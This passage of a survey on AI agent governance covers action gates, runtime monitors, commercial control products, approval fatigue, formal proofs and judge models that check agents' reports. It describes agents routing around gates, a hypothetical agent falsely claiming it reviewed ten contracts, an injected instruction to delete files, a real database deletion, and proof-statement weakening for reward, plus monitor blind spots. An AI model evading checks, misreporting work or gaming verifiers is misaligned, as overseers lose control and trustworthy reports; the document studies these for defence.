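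One reason duties are harder to enforce than prohibitions is theoretical. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider considered monitors that watch a program's steps and can intervene only by halting the program. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A safety property forbids something bad, and any violation happens at a definite point in the run, after which nothing can undo it.

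"Never email anyone except the client" is a safety property, because the monitor can halt the agent just before a forbidden email. A rule that the agent must eventually send the client a summary is not a safety property, because the monitor never detects a definite violation while the agent could still send it later. Halting the agent would prevent it from sending the summary.

A deadline helps a monitor detect an unmet duty but does not help enforce it. If the log entry is still missing after the 60 seconds, stopping the agent will not write it. AgenticRei's alert makes sense because it passes the unmet duty to someone who can still act on it.

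Agent-C can make the model generate a different call instead of only halting. But it also cannot enforce rules about the future, such as "after opening a file, the agent must close it", because it cannot force the model to close the file. If the model ends its run with the file still open, Agent-C marks the run as having ended in error, and its proof of compliance covers only the runs without that mark.

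### Checks that look further ahead

The gates so far judge one proposed action at a time. Dantas and colleagues review three systems that try to find trouble earlier.

ProbGuard estimates how likely a run is to reach an unsafe state and intervenes when that chance gets too high. It bases the estimate on records of past runs, from which it learns how likely an agent is to move from each state to the next. In driving tests, it gave up to 15.84 seconds of warning without false alarms. With household agents, it cut unsafe behavior by 65%, and the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks. It needs many past runs from the same kind of work, which a new deployment does not have.

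Google's VeriGuard does the difficult reasoning before deployment, when it generates a policy for the agent's behavior and formally verifies it. It then uses the policy to filter actions during the run. Dantas and colleagues consider it the closest of the systems they reviewed to a guarantee that covers whole runs and also works for agents that plan as they go. But the policy has to be finite, and someone must specify it in advance.

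AgentProof checks an agent workflow without observing its runs. It extracts the graph of possible steps and checks every route through it, for example to see whether an agent could reach a sensitive step without human approval. Among 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a policy that required a human checkpoint. The check takes under a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. AgentProof could detect a route to the email tool that bypasses the lawyer in the law firm's workflow, but only if that workflow has a fixed graph.

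### What blocking does to the task

The safe success rate measures compliance and task completion together:

SSR = (tasks completed correctly with no rule broken) ÷ (all tasks attempted)

A corrupt success adds nothing to this rate, and neither does an agent that obeys every rule and never finishes the task.

The best-known result on this measure comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), the τ-bench study mentioned earlier. Its gate blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but agents took other unsafe routes, and safe success stayed under 5% in most settings. The study tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 customer-service episodes. In one setup, the model called its tools directly. In the others, the same model also acted as planner and checker, and the checker could reject a proposed action and send it back for revision. The strictest setup gave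 the checker the airline's or shop's safety rules.

This gate was much weaker than the ones described above because it was a prompted model with no formal rules and shared the weaknesses of the agent it was checking. It was also not fail-closed, because after three rejections in a row the agent's last proposal ran anyway, though this happened in only 28 episodes. The 94% figure is for one model in one domain, and it is hard to reconcile with the researchers' audit of the logs, which found violations in more than 90% of that model's episodes in the same domain. The checker and the audit probably counted different things as violations.

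The results of Dantas and colleagues do not show that blocking lowers safe success, although they list the finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR" and the study is often read that way. Safe success was close to zero even without the gate. With the strictest checker, it stayed at 0% for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks and rose from 0 to 0.6% on retail tasks. For GLM-4-9B, it rose from 0.7 to 4.7% on airline tasks and from 2.6 to 2.9% on retail tasks. None of these rates fell, and most of the changes are within the variation between runs.

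Rejections did not seem to cause many tasks to fail. Counting both safe and unsafe completions, agents completed 21.3% of episodes that had no rejections or errors and 18.7% of those in which the checker rejected something. These agents were weak and failed most of their tasks whether or not the checker rejected anything.

Sah and colleagues did measure computation, and the setups with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the agent alone. Some of that increase came from the added planner, which a gate does not need.

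Agent-C's results on the same benchmark look very different. In the ICLR 2026 conference abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, compliance rises from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the share of tasks completed within the rules, which is the same measure as the safe success rate, rises from 66.1% to 69.3%. For GPT-5, compliance rises from 83.7% to 100% and the safe success rate from 61.0% to 64.3%. The preprint's abstract gives higher success rates for both models, but its detailed results match the conference figures.

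Kamath and colleagues also ran the open model Qwen3-32B with three gates. One was DynaGuard, a judge model that reads the policy written in plain English. The table gives the percentage of runs that followed the rules, and then the percentage that followed the rules and completed the task.

| Gate | Retail: followed the rules | Retail: safe success | Airline: followed the rules | Airline: safe success |
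|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 17.3 |
| DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 69.4 | 17.0 |
| AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 79.3 | 38.7 |
| Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 100 | 35.8 |

This is better evidence of how blocking affects task success, because the agent and the tasks stay the same while the gate changes. In retail, the judge model reduced safe success by more than half, while both systems with formal rules raised it. A gate can raise safe success by blocking an action that would break a rule and letting the agent continue, because the run would otherwise have counted as a failure. Agent-C's ability to rewind the model does not explain the whole gain, since AgentSpec only rejected the call with an error message and still did well, slightly better than Agent-C on airline tasks.

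The comparison is weakened because Agent-C's developers ran it and wrote the rules for both Agent-C and AgentSpec. They also had τ-bench's policy document to work from, which is short and fairly precise. Ordinary tasks took longer with Agent-C, averaging 480 seconds compared with 333 without a gate.

The type of checker probably accounts for much of the difference from Sah and colleagues' results, along with a different definition of a violation. Better base models do not fully explain it, because Qwen3-8B is no larger than the models in their study, and its safe success on retail tasks still rose from 11.3% to 42.1% with Agent-C. Nobody has yet settled the question by running both gates on the same agent with the same audit. The evidence so far suggests that precise rules with access to the system's records can improve safe success, while a judge model used as a gate may well reduce it.

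### Turning a policy into correct rules

Formal gates therefore depend on someone translating a written policy into formal rules, and errors in the translation are easy to miss. For example, a programmer might turn "review every contract before you write to the client" into "open all ten files before sending any email". An agent could then open each file and ignore its contents, and the gate would still report 100% compliance. The rule would also block a sensible email asking the client for a missing page.

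Language models can write the rules, but older results were poor. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. Its translations were grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. These figures are too old to be much of a guide to current models, but the gap between valid and correct translations is still the right thing to test for.

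Wang, Poskitt and Sun had OpenAI's o1, an older model, write AgentSpec rules. For household robots, the rules missed 29% of the risky cases. Some were too narrow, such as one that didn't cover heating a kettle full of wine. Others were too broad. Asked for a rule against pouring liquids when the result would be unsafe, o1 banned all pouring, including watering plants. For the coding agent, the rules caught 87% of the risky code, but they protected the sensitive files that appeared in o1's examples and missed similar ones. Mistakes like these are hard to spot without testing the rules on new cases.

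Newer models seem to do better. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the retail policy in plain English and had it write the Agent-C rules. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the generated rules gave the same compliance and task success as the handwritten ones, although they contained some unnecessary checks. This is encouraging, but it is only one policy, and the researchers had handwritten rules to compare against. A company that writes rules for a new kind of work has no such rules for comparison, however good the model is.

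### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues rated the field's nine main claims with GRADE, a scale from medicine that rates how far a reported figure is likely to be from the true one. Seven received the lowest grade, "Very Low", which means further studies will probably produce substantially different numbers. The seven include claims about perfect compliance under formal rules, ProbGuard's early warnings, AgentProof's speed and the τ-bench result on blocking. Most of the seven rest on one study each, in a narrow domain, and Dantas and colleagues found no independent replication of the τ-bench figures.

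Only one person selected the review's 38 studies, and when the team repeated its searches in September 2026, it found ten eligible papers that the original search had missed. The grades may also be generous, because the reviewers started each claim at "High", whereas GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at "Low". The two claims that reached "Moderate" don't concern whether a gate works. One is that no agent scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark, and the other is that models usually write grammatically valid logic.

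## Governance products and which controls are in use

Amazon, Google and Microsoft now offer action gates that companies can put in front of their own agents. Amazon and Microsoft rely mainly on written rules that ordinary software evaluates, while Google has a judge model decide. All three explain in detail how their gates stop forbidden actions, but leave customers to check whether an agent's final report is true.

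### Microsoft's toolkit and specification

Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit in April 2026 as free, open-source software. Its core package is an action gate, and Microsoft says 99% of its checks take less than 0.1 milliseconds. Among the six other packages, one gives each agent a cryptographic identity and a trust score from 0 to 1,000, and another includes a switch for shutting an agent down in an emergency.

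OWASP, a software security nonprofit, lists the ten main risks of AI agents. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes the product as the first to address all ten with deterministic rules, which always give the same verdict on the same input. Microsoft matched the risks to the features itself, and some of the features don't fit that description well. The toolkit uses an intent classifier against goal hijacking, in which an attacker gives the agent a new aim, and a majority vote across models against poisoned memory. Both methods can be wrong even if the rules around them are fast and predictable, and Microsoft concedes that "no security layer is a silver bullet".

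A later addition, the Agent Control Specification, standardizes how an agent's harness checks the rules. Microsoft explains that existing policy languages such as Rego can be used to decide whether to allow a request, but cannot represent an agent loop. The specification adds a loop with eight points, and a company writes a single file, called a manifest, to attach policies to any of them. The last column of the table shows what the law firm with the ten contracts might check at each point.

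| Interception point | What a policy can inspect | Possible check at the law firm |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | The agent's configuration and environment | Is this the right client's folder? |
| `input` | The user's request | Does it mention another client? |
| `pre_model_call` | Everything about to go to the model | Are there privileged documents in the prompt? |
| `post_model_call` | The model's response | Has the model proposed something off limits? |
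| `pre_tool_call` | The tool's name and arguments | Is the email addressed to the client? |
| `post_tool_call` | The tool's result | Does a contract contain hidden instructions? |
| `output` | The final response to the user | Does it reveal confidential terms? |
| `agent_shutdown` | The state at the end of the session | Is the log complete? |

At each point, the policy receives a standard input with up to five parts:

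- the name of the interception point
- the item to judge, such as the address and text of an email
- a snapshot of the wider context, such as the user's role and earlier tool calls
- annotations, which are the results of any classifiers or judge models that ran first
- information about the tool, such as its security clearance

The policy returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, deny or escalate. It can also trigger the removal of sensitive text. The system is designed to block the agent's action if the policy, evidence gathering or verdict processing fails.

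Microsoft's worked example is an email agent that must not write to anyone outside the company. The manifest attaches one Rego policy to `pre_tool_call`. The harness passes the name of the email tool and the recipient's address, and the verdict is "deny" for an outside address. Python and Node programs get the same verdict from the same manifest. The manifest declares version 0.3.1-beta, so the specification is still in pre-release.

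### What the harness must supply

The rule in the email example can be checked with only an address. Microsoft's main argument for the specification uses a harder case, in which an agent may post to the chat service Slack only until it has read a confidential document. Checking this rule, like any other that depends on the agent's earlier steps, requires a record of those steps.

The specification doesn't keep that record. Each check is independent, so the harness has to put all the session information the policy needs into the snapshot, including earlier tool calls, the sensitivity of the data so far and any approvals. If the harness doesn't record that the agent opened a confidential file, the snapshot is the same as if the agent had never opened it, and the policy would probably allow the message. Fail-closed handling wouldn't help, because the gate detects no failure.

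The harness must also call the gate and follow its decision. Kaptein and colleagues identified this assumption of complete interception, and stating it in a specification does not guarantee that it holds.

### Rules at Amazon's gateway

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, runs its gate as a service called Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. It became generally available on March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). It sits at a gateway between agents and their tools. Once a customer switches it on, it blocks every tool call unless a rule permits it, and it hides tools that the rules would never let the agent use.

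The policy rules in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore are written in Cedar, an open-source policy language. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example rule that lets a shop's agent apply a bulk discount if the customer has Platinum status and orders at least 50 items, none of them limited editions or seasonal specials. The customer's status comes from the login system, so the model can't invent it, but the agent supplies the quantity in its tool call. If the agent writes 50 when the customer ordered five, the call still satisfies the rule, and only the discount tool could catch the mistake.

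Customers can write rules in plain English and have a language model translate them into Cedar. Software then checks that each rule refers to real tools, and a mathematical analysis looks for logical errors. The analysis can detect a refund rule that would never allow a refund because it requires a customer to be both Gold and Platinum. It can also detect conflicts, such as one rule that permits Gold customers' refunds under $100 and another that forbids their refunds under $500. In Cedar, a prohibition overrides a permission, so these customers would get no refunds.

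The analysis is perhaps most useful when someone edits a rule. Suppose a company blocks discounts on limited editions, and an employee adds the condition "and the quantity is over 200". The extra condition makes the rule look stricter, but a discounted order for 73 limited-edition items, which it used to block, now goes through. The analysis shows that the new version is more permissive, but not whether the employee intended that.

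AWS tells customers they can intercept and evaluate "all agent tool calls", but according to its more precise article on Cedar, the rules apply to all tool traffic that goes through the gateway.

Cedar also has no memory of earlier events, which keeps its rules fast and easy to analyze. A Cedar rule alone therefore can't hold back the law firm's email until the agent has opened all ten files. AWS has added rules about sequences of actions in a new open-source language called Dogwood, according to AInauten's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*.

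### Greenlight and the limits of its proofs

AWS Greenlight, which went into preview on December 1, 2026, applies more of this mathematics. It drafts rules from a company's procedures, data and past agent behavior. Before the rules take effect, it searches the possible orders of tool calls for one that would break a rule. According to *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026), Greenlight also looks for combinations of access that could let an agent do something nobody intended. The gateway then enforces the rules on each call.

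AWS says the kind of reasoning Greenlight uses proves or disproves statements "with 100% certainty" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). Its press release, *亚马逊云科技推出Amazon Greenlight 让企业真正信任AI Agent*, also presents Greenlight as the first service of its kind. The analyst Frank Dickson, quoted at length in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), calls the advance checking of rules real progress, but points out that AgentCore Policy and Microsoft's toolkit already enforced rules outside the agent.

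Dickson also credits AWS with documenting what the proofs assume. They assume that each tool accurately reports what it did, so they don't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule about one spelling of a value does not cover another spelling. The permissions check covers the gateway the customer names and doesn't rule out the agent reaching a different one. More broadly, Dickson argues that mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent, but not that it is right.

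### A judge model at Google's gateway

Google's semantic governance policies, in preview as of November 2026, are rules that customers write in English, not in a formal language. A judge model applies them directly. According to Google Cloud's documentation, a gateway intercepts the model's response before it reaches the agent. It sends any proposed tool call to the judge, with the user's prompt, the conversation so far and the rules. The judge checks whether the call fits what the user asked for and obeys the rules. If the call fails either test, the gateway replaces it with a denial and a reason, which the agent can pass on to the user.

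*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of an agent for a finance team. The agent's one rule is that unreleased quarterly results may be sent only to company addresses. The gate lets through an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. In a third case, a planning document contains a hidden instruction to delete some draft forecasts, and the agent tries to follow it. The gate blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

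With AgentCore Policy, a model translates the English rules once, and staff can inspect the result before it takes effect. Google's judge model interprets the English rules again for every call. This suits rules that are hard to formalize, but Google warns that verdicts may vary and advises customers to try the policies in a "dry run" before enforcing them. That seems wise, because another judge model did poorly as a gate in the retail tests by Kamath and colleagues.

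Google's judge also relies on the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies, so if a rule depends on the date of an earnings release, the customer has to put that date in the agent's instructions. The service does not evaluate streamed responses, which a model delivers piece by piece as it writes them, so an agent that streams its responses would presumably go unchecked.

### Controls on a whole agent

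In October 2026 Microsoft announced controls that act on a whole agent instead of a single tool call. *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026) reports that new features in Microsoft 365 E7, a business subscription, and Project Perception, a security system, will assess each agent's risk. They can then block the agent from making changes, require a person to intervene, or shut it down. Blocking changes could still leave the agent able to read files.

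### Whether anything checks the final report

Suppose the law firm's agent opens only seven contracts, then ends its run with the message "I reviewed all ten contracts". The table shows what each product would do about that message, based on its maker's description or, for the October controls, Bishop's report.

| Product | What it judges | Does it check that the final report is true? |
|---|---|---|
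| Agent Governance Toolkit | Actions before they run | No |
| Agent Control Specification | Eight points, including the final response | Only if the customer writes a policy for it |
| AgentCore Policy | Tool calls through the gateway | No |
| Greenlight | Tool calls, and the rules themselves | No |
| Google's semantic governance policies | Proposed tool calls | No |
| Microsoft's October controls | The agent's level of risk | No |

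Amazon's gate receives only tool calls, so an agent's closing message never reaches it. Google's gateway receives the model's whole response, but the judge examines only the tool calls. A separate Google scanner checks responses for problems such as personal data.

If the agent puts the same claim in an email to the client, the gates do receive the text. Amazon's customers can have another service score the text of a call from 0 to 1 and block the call if the score crosses a threshold, as Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* shows. But these scores measure whether content is safe, and "I reviewed all ten contracts" is safe even if it is false. Google's judge has a better chance of catching the claim, because the firm could write a rule against claiming to have reviewed an unopened contract, and the judge could check whether any files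 are missing from the conversation. Google does not list this use for its service.

The Agent Control Specification comes closest to a real check. At the `output` point, a policy can examine the agent's final response. The snapshot can include the list of files the agent opened, and a judge model can annotate the claim "all ten". The policy could then compare the claim with the list and return "deny". Microsoft has provided a good place for this check, but the law firm would have to write the policy and make sure that the harness, not the agent, keeps the list.

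The makers of these products use words such as "verification" and "proof" for things other than checking an agent's work. Microsoft's toolkit offers "automated governance verification", which grades a deployment against regulations and security standards. InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance from Policy to Runtime Enforcement* (2026) describes a Microsoft architecture with four functions, the last of which is "proof", meaning audit evidence that an organization has met its governance requirements. Amazon's AgentCore Evaluations comes closer to checking the work itself. AWS's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) presents it as a way for developers to inspect an agent's quality continuously. It might well reveal that an agent often misreports its work, but blocking is handled by a separate product, Policy, so a poor evaluation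 would not by itself stop a false report from reaching a client.

### What 21 production systems used

A product launch shows what customers can buy, not what agents run with. The best count of controls in actual systems comes from three researchers at UCLA. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 59 academic papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. The systems include Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Devin and ChatGPT. The researchers sorted the controls into five categories:

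| Control | How it works | Papers | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope limits | The user sets which files, tools or networks the agent can reach | 4 | 16 of 21 |
| Human approval | The agent pauses until the user allows an action | 5 | 15 of 21 |
| Written policies | Someone writes rules for the agent's behavior | 13 | 14 of 21 |
| Trust labeling | People label data or tools as trusted or not, and the labels affect later decisions | 8 | 0 of 21 |
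| Intent anchoring | The system checks each action against what the user asked for | 5 | 0 of 21 |

Five of the policy layers counted among the 14 systems with written policies are text files that the model reads and is supposed to follow, including the instruction files in Claude Code and Cursor. Kaptein and colleagues would not count these files as policies. Claude Code also has a list of blocked commands that ordinary software enforces.

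Wang, Li and Tian present the two zeros as a mismatch between industry and academia. Their abstract describes trust labeling and intent anchoring as the approaches academics study most, but in their table, written policies have the most papers by a wide margin, and intent anchoring has no more papers than human approval.

Their main explanation for the pattern is that companies learned from experience to rely on people. A request like "fix this bug" leaves out much of what the user wants, and no model can recover information the user never gave. Hidden instructions that mislead an agent can also mislead a judge model. These arguments are reasonable, but the count can't show why companies made their choices. Companies may also have chosen approval prompts because they are easy to build and leave the decision, and perhaps the blame, with the user.

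Wang, Li and Tian suggest more specific reasons why companies have not adopted trust labeling or intent anchoring. Effort doesn't seem to explain the lack of trust labeling, because companies have not adopted the versions that need little labeling either. The researchers think users can judge whether an action is risky but don't naturally think of a data source as trusted or untrusted. Intent anchoring requires no effort from users, but it may be hard to sell because they never see it working, and it may confuse them when an agent refuses to do what they just asked. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations.

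### Approval fatigue

Requiring a person's consent for every sensitive action is a weaker control in practice than it should be, because people stop reading the requests. This is called approval fatigue. Wang, Li and Tian give the example of asking Claude Code to "refactor the authentication module", which can produce dozens of prompts, one for each file edit and command. They compare this to browser security warnings, and write that users click through more than 90% of them unread. That figure is doubtful, because the study they cite for it is about security analysts and their alarms.

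Permission prompts often give people little information. By default, ChatGPT's actions and the agent Manus ask for permission with almost no context. Many other systems show the raw command, which helps programmers but few other people. The most informative displays, such as a comparison of a file before and after an edit, are less common.

Companies have tried several ways to reduce the number of prompts:

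- An "always allow" button approves all later actions of the same kind. It is the most common remedy, and each click permanently widens what the agent may do.
- A sandbox, which confines the agent to certain files and networks, allows everything inside it without asking. Anthropic reports that this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. It is only as safe as the sandbox's settings.
- Approval of a whole plan replaces approval of each step, as in Devin. The user answers fewer questions but sees less detail.
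- Full automatic modes, which Cursor and GitHub's Copilot CLI offer, skip the prompts entirely.

Wang, Li and Tian favor having the system estimate the risk of each action and request approval only for the dangerous ones. The research system RTBAS did this and stopped every targeted attack in its tests, while reducing the agent's usefulness by only 2%. None of the 21 systems had adopted this approach, although Codex does something similar by requesting approval only when an action would leave the sandbox.

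Agents also tend to gain permissions and never lose them. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. Wang, Li and Tian attribute the deletion to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to live data during a development task. They found only two systems, OpenClaw and Cursor's administrator settings, with any support for narrowing an agent's permissions. Microsoft's October controls would help because they can remove an agent's ability to make changes.

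AWS cites approval fatigue as a reason to make rules, not people, the main control, but someone still has to approve the rules. Greenlight proposes improved rules when it encounters new situations, and the customer's team reviews them. There are probably far fewer rules than actions, so the team can give each rule more attention. But approving a bad rule matters more than approving a bad action, because the rule applies to every later call. The limited-edition example shows how easily a reviewer could misread a small change.

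### Whether the two zeros still hold

With Google's release, the count for intent anchoring is no longer zero. Its check closely fits the UCLA definition because a model checks each proposed action against the user's request. The check is on by default and works even if the customer writes no rules. It also gives a reason for each refusal, which should reduce the confusion that Wang, Li and Tian expected.

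Google's check is still a preview, offered as a layer for other companies' agents, so its release doesn't show how many agents in production use it. The researchers' objection about hidden instructions also applies to this check, because the judge reads the conversation history, which may contain the same malicious text that misled the agent.

The change for trust labeling is smaller. Microsoft's specification has fields for security labels and clearances, and its email example gives the email tool an "internal" clearance. But the harness has to carry information about sensitive data from one step to the next, and the specification is still in beta, so it is not evidence that production systems use labels.

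The original count of zero for trust labeling is also partly due to the researchers' method. Salesforce's agent platform already labeled data internally, but they didn't count this because users can't see the labels. They did not apply the same standard to intent anchoring, which they describe as mostly invisible to users. If they had counted hidden labels, the total for trust labeling would probably have been at least one.

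## How finished work is checked: tests, proofs and second models

An action gate can stop an agent from sending a forbidden email, but someone still has to check whether the finished work is correct. The table lists five ways to do that, ordered by how much judgment each requires.

| Check | What goes in | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing state | A system's final state and the values it should have | The listed values were right at the time of the check | Values nobody listed, and how the agent got there |
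| Running tests | A program, some inputs and the expected results | The program behaved correctly on those inputs | Every other input |
| Checking a formal proof | A model of the program, a stated property and a proof | The property holds in the model for every input it covers | Whether the model fits the program and the property fits the need |
| Asking a judge model | The work, the instructions and any evidence the judge can reach | The judge accepted the work | Whether the judge was right |
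| Asking a person | The work and as much evidence as the person has time for | The person accepted the work | Anything the person misread or skipped |

Comparisons, tests and proofs also depend on judgment, but people exercise it beforehand, when they choose the values, the inputs or the property.

### Comparing state and running tests

A state comparison doesn't use the agent's closing message, so a confident tone can't influence the result. τ²-bench makes this kind of comparison when it checks the database for a refund. But the method needs an answer key, which most real jobs don't have. The law firm could check that the client's email is in the sent folder and that the summary has ten headings. It could not specify in advance what each section of the summary should contain, because that is what it wanted the agent to find out.

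Tests have a similar problem, since someone has to know the right result for each input. Fuzzing avoids this by feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and looking only for crashes, which are nearly always faults. The blog post *log who watches the watchers* describes a Claude agent that fuzzed a compression library over a weekend and ran it more than 105 million times. Those runs could cover only a small fraction of the possible inputs, since there are about 4.3 billion different four-byte files alone.

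### The proofs for 123 libraries

A formal proof can cover all of those files at once. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Anthropic and the startup Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz project. The researchers turned the expected outcome of each test into a formal statement about the compiled program, and Claude wrote a proof of it. The kernel of Rocq, a proof checker, then accepted or rejected the proof.

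The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each one establishes that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, under these conditions:

- The input is smaller than 64 MB.
- The program is a single-threaded, self-contained binary for RISC-V, a type of processor.
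- Linux behaves as it does in the project's model, and the program has a fixed amount of memory.

The work took a few weeks. It produced about 180 million lines of proof according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), or a billion according to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026). Nobody has to read the proof, because Rocq's kernel checks it, as the receiver's proof checker does in Necula's scheme.

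OpenNET reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Where Claude had to change the code, the proof applies only to the changed version. Anthropic is also publishing the formal statements that Claude could not prove, so the 239 entry points are the successes from a larger set.

"Exits normally" is a weak property. A library that read every XML file as an empty document would satisfy it, as long as it never crashed. The proofs also don't cover parts of a library that the fuzz tests never reach. For the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression code, Claude proved the much stronger property that the code conforms to the published standard for the format. This was possible because a precise standard already existed.

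### What a proof depends on

A proof checker can't check whether the model matches the real program or whether the property is the one people wanted. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that these two questions are now the bottleneck, because AI has made proofs easy to produce. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still needed, but their examples are convincing.

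Etcd is a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines using a method called Raft. Researchers asked Claude to write a formal model of Etcd's code. Claude returned more or less the model printed in the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored close to 100% on syntax but only around 46% on agreement with the real code.

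The other example is a false statement that became provable. A model had to formalize the claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 3ˣ. The model wrote:

```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ restricts x to the natural numbers, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so a proof checker would accept a proof of this theorem even though the theorem is useless. An agent rewarded whenever the checker accepts its proof has a reason to weaken statements this way.

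A sensible theorem can leave a lot open too. The compression library in *log who watches the watchers* has a machine-checked proof that, for any data smaller than one gigabyte:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

A compressor that returned every file unchanged would satisfy this equation. The equation also doesn't cover damaged or malicious files that the compressor never produced.

Anthropic's project was fairly well protected against both problems. It proved properties of the compiled code, so Claude could not misdescribe the program, though people still have to trust the models of the processor and Linux. The properties came from existing fuzz tests, so Claude could not choose easier ones.

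When a model writes the property to be proved, someone has to review it. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose formal statements of graduate-level mathematics compiled 89.5% of the time but had the right meaning only 60.5% of the time. They also cite a study of program specifications in which judge models missed a quarter of the faulty ones. AI-written proofs are still useful, because trying to formalize a program is a very good way to find bugs. For example, the head of Claude Code got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. But for most office work, including the law firm's summary, nobody can state the desired property formally.

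### How accurate judge models are

Judge models can be accurate when they answer specific questions and can look up the evidence. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) compared five systems on 100 jobs that Claude Opus 4.8 had done as a personal assistant, such as auditing a user's subscriptions. People had marked 2,586 criteria as met or unmet, and roughly 30% were unmet. The comparison uses F1, which combines the share of unmet criteria a system finds with the share of its "unmet" verdicts that are right. A perfect score is 1.

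All five systems ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Autorubric, which reads only the agent's final response, scored 0.65. Gandalf, which can also inspect the files and data the agent left behind, scored 0.92. Sauron, the researchers' own system, also searches the record of the run and scored 0.96. Sauron did far better than the judges in Advani's tests that were misled by false reports of success, but those judges were older and had to decide whether a whole task had succeeded.

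Judges do much worse at deciding which of two ideas is better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs on which the researchers felt confident and tended to agree. A human researcher would match the preferred answer an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 matched it 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

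With only 92 pairs, the 60% score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote both proposals in every pair, so a model's preference for its own writing can't explain the low score.

The findings differ when a benchmark measures results instead of opinions. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the outcomes to plan the next round. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). Planning experiments is a different skill from choosing between proposals, and the two benchmarks tested different models. Still, the models in *TasteVal* could find out that an idea was bad by trying it, which a judge that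 only reads proposals can't do. An organization that can run the work and measure the result probably shouldn't ask a judge to predict it.

### Checking one claim at a time

Sauron makes a judge's verdict depend on small claims that something else has checked. It takes a list of criteria for the job, the agent's final response, the files and data at the end, and the record of the run. An investigator model searches these through queries that each return a limited amount of text. When it finds something relevant, it submits what the paper calls an evidence atom:

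a = (x, t, ℓ)

Here x is the claim, t is the type of evidence and ℓ is the location of the source. Sauron fetches the source again from ℓ and rejects the claim if it can't retrieve it. If the claim is exact, such as a savings goal of $20,000, ordinary software compares the values. If the claim needs interpretation, a separate model call checks whether the source supports it. This call receives the claim and the cited passage but not the investigator's reasoning, which might bias its judgment.

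The investigator then proposes a verdict of "met" or "unmet" on each criterion. A further step accepts the verdict only if verified claims support it, and Sauron stores the verdict with its evidence.

For the ten-contract case, suppose the law firm includes the criterion "The agent opened all ten contracts before it sent the summary". The investigator might submit these claims:

| Claim (x) | Type of evidence (t) | Location (ℓ) | Result |
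|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's closing message states that it reviewed all ten contracts | Final response | The closing message | Verified |
| The agent opened contract 3 | Event in the run | The tool call that opened contract 3 | Verified |
| The agent opened contract 8 | Event in the run | No such tool call exists | Rejected |

The claim about the closing message is true, but under Sauron's instructions the investigator may not accept a criterion as met on the agent's word. With no evidence for contract 8, the verdict is "unmet". To show that the agent never opened the file, the investigator would have to check every recorded file opening, because a search might find nothing only because the investigator searched for the wrong name.

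Sauron checks work only against the criteria it is given. If the firm had asked only for a section on each contract, Sauron could have missed the false claim.

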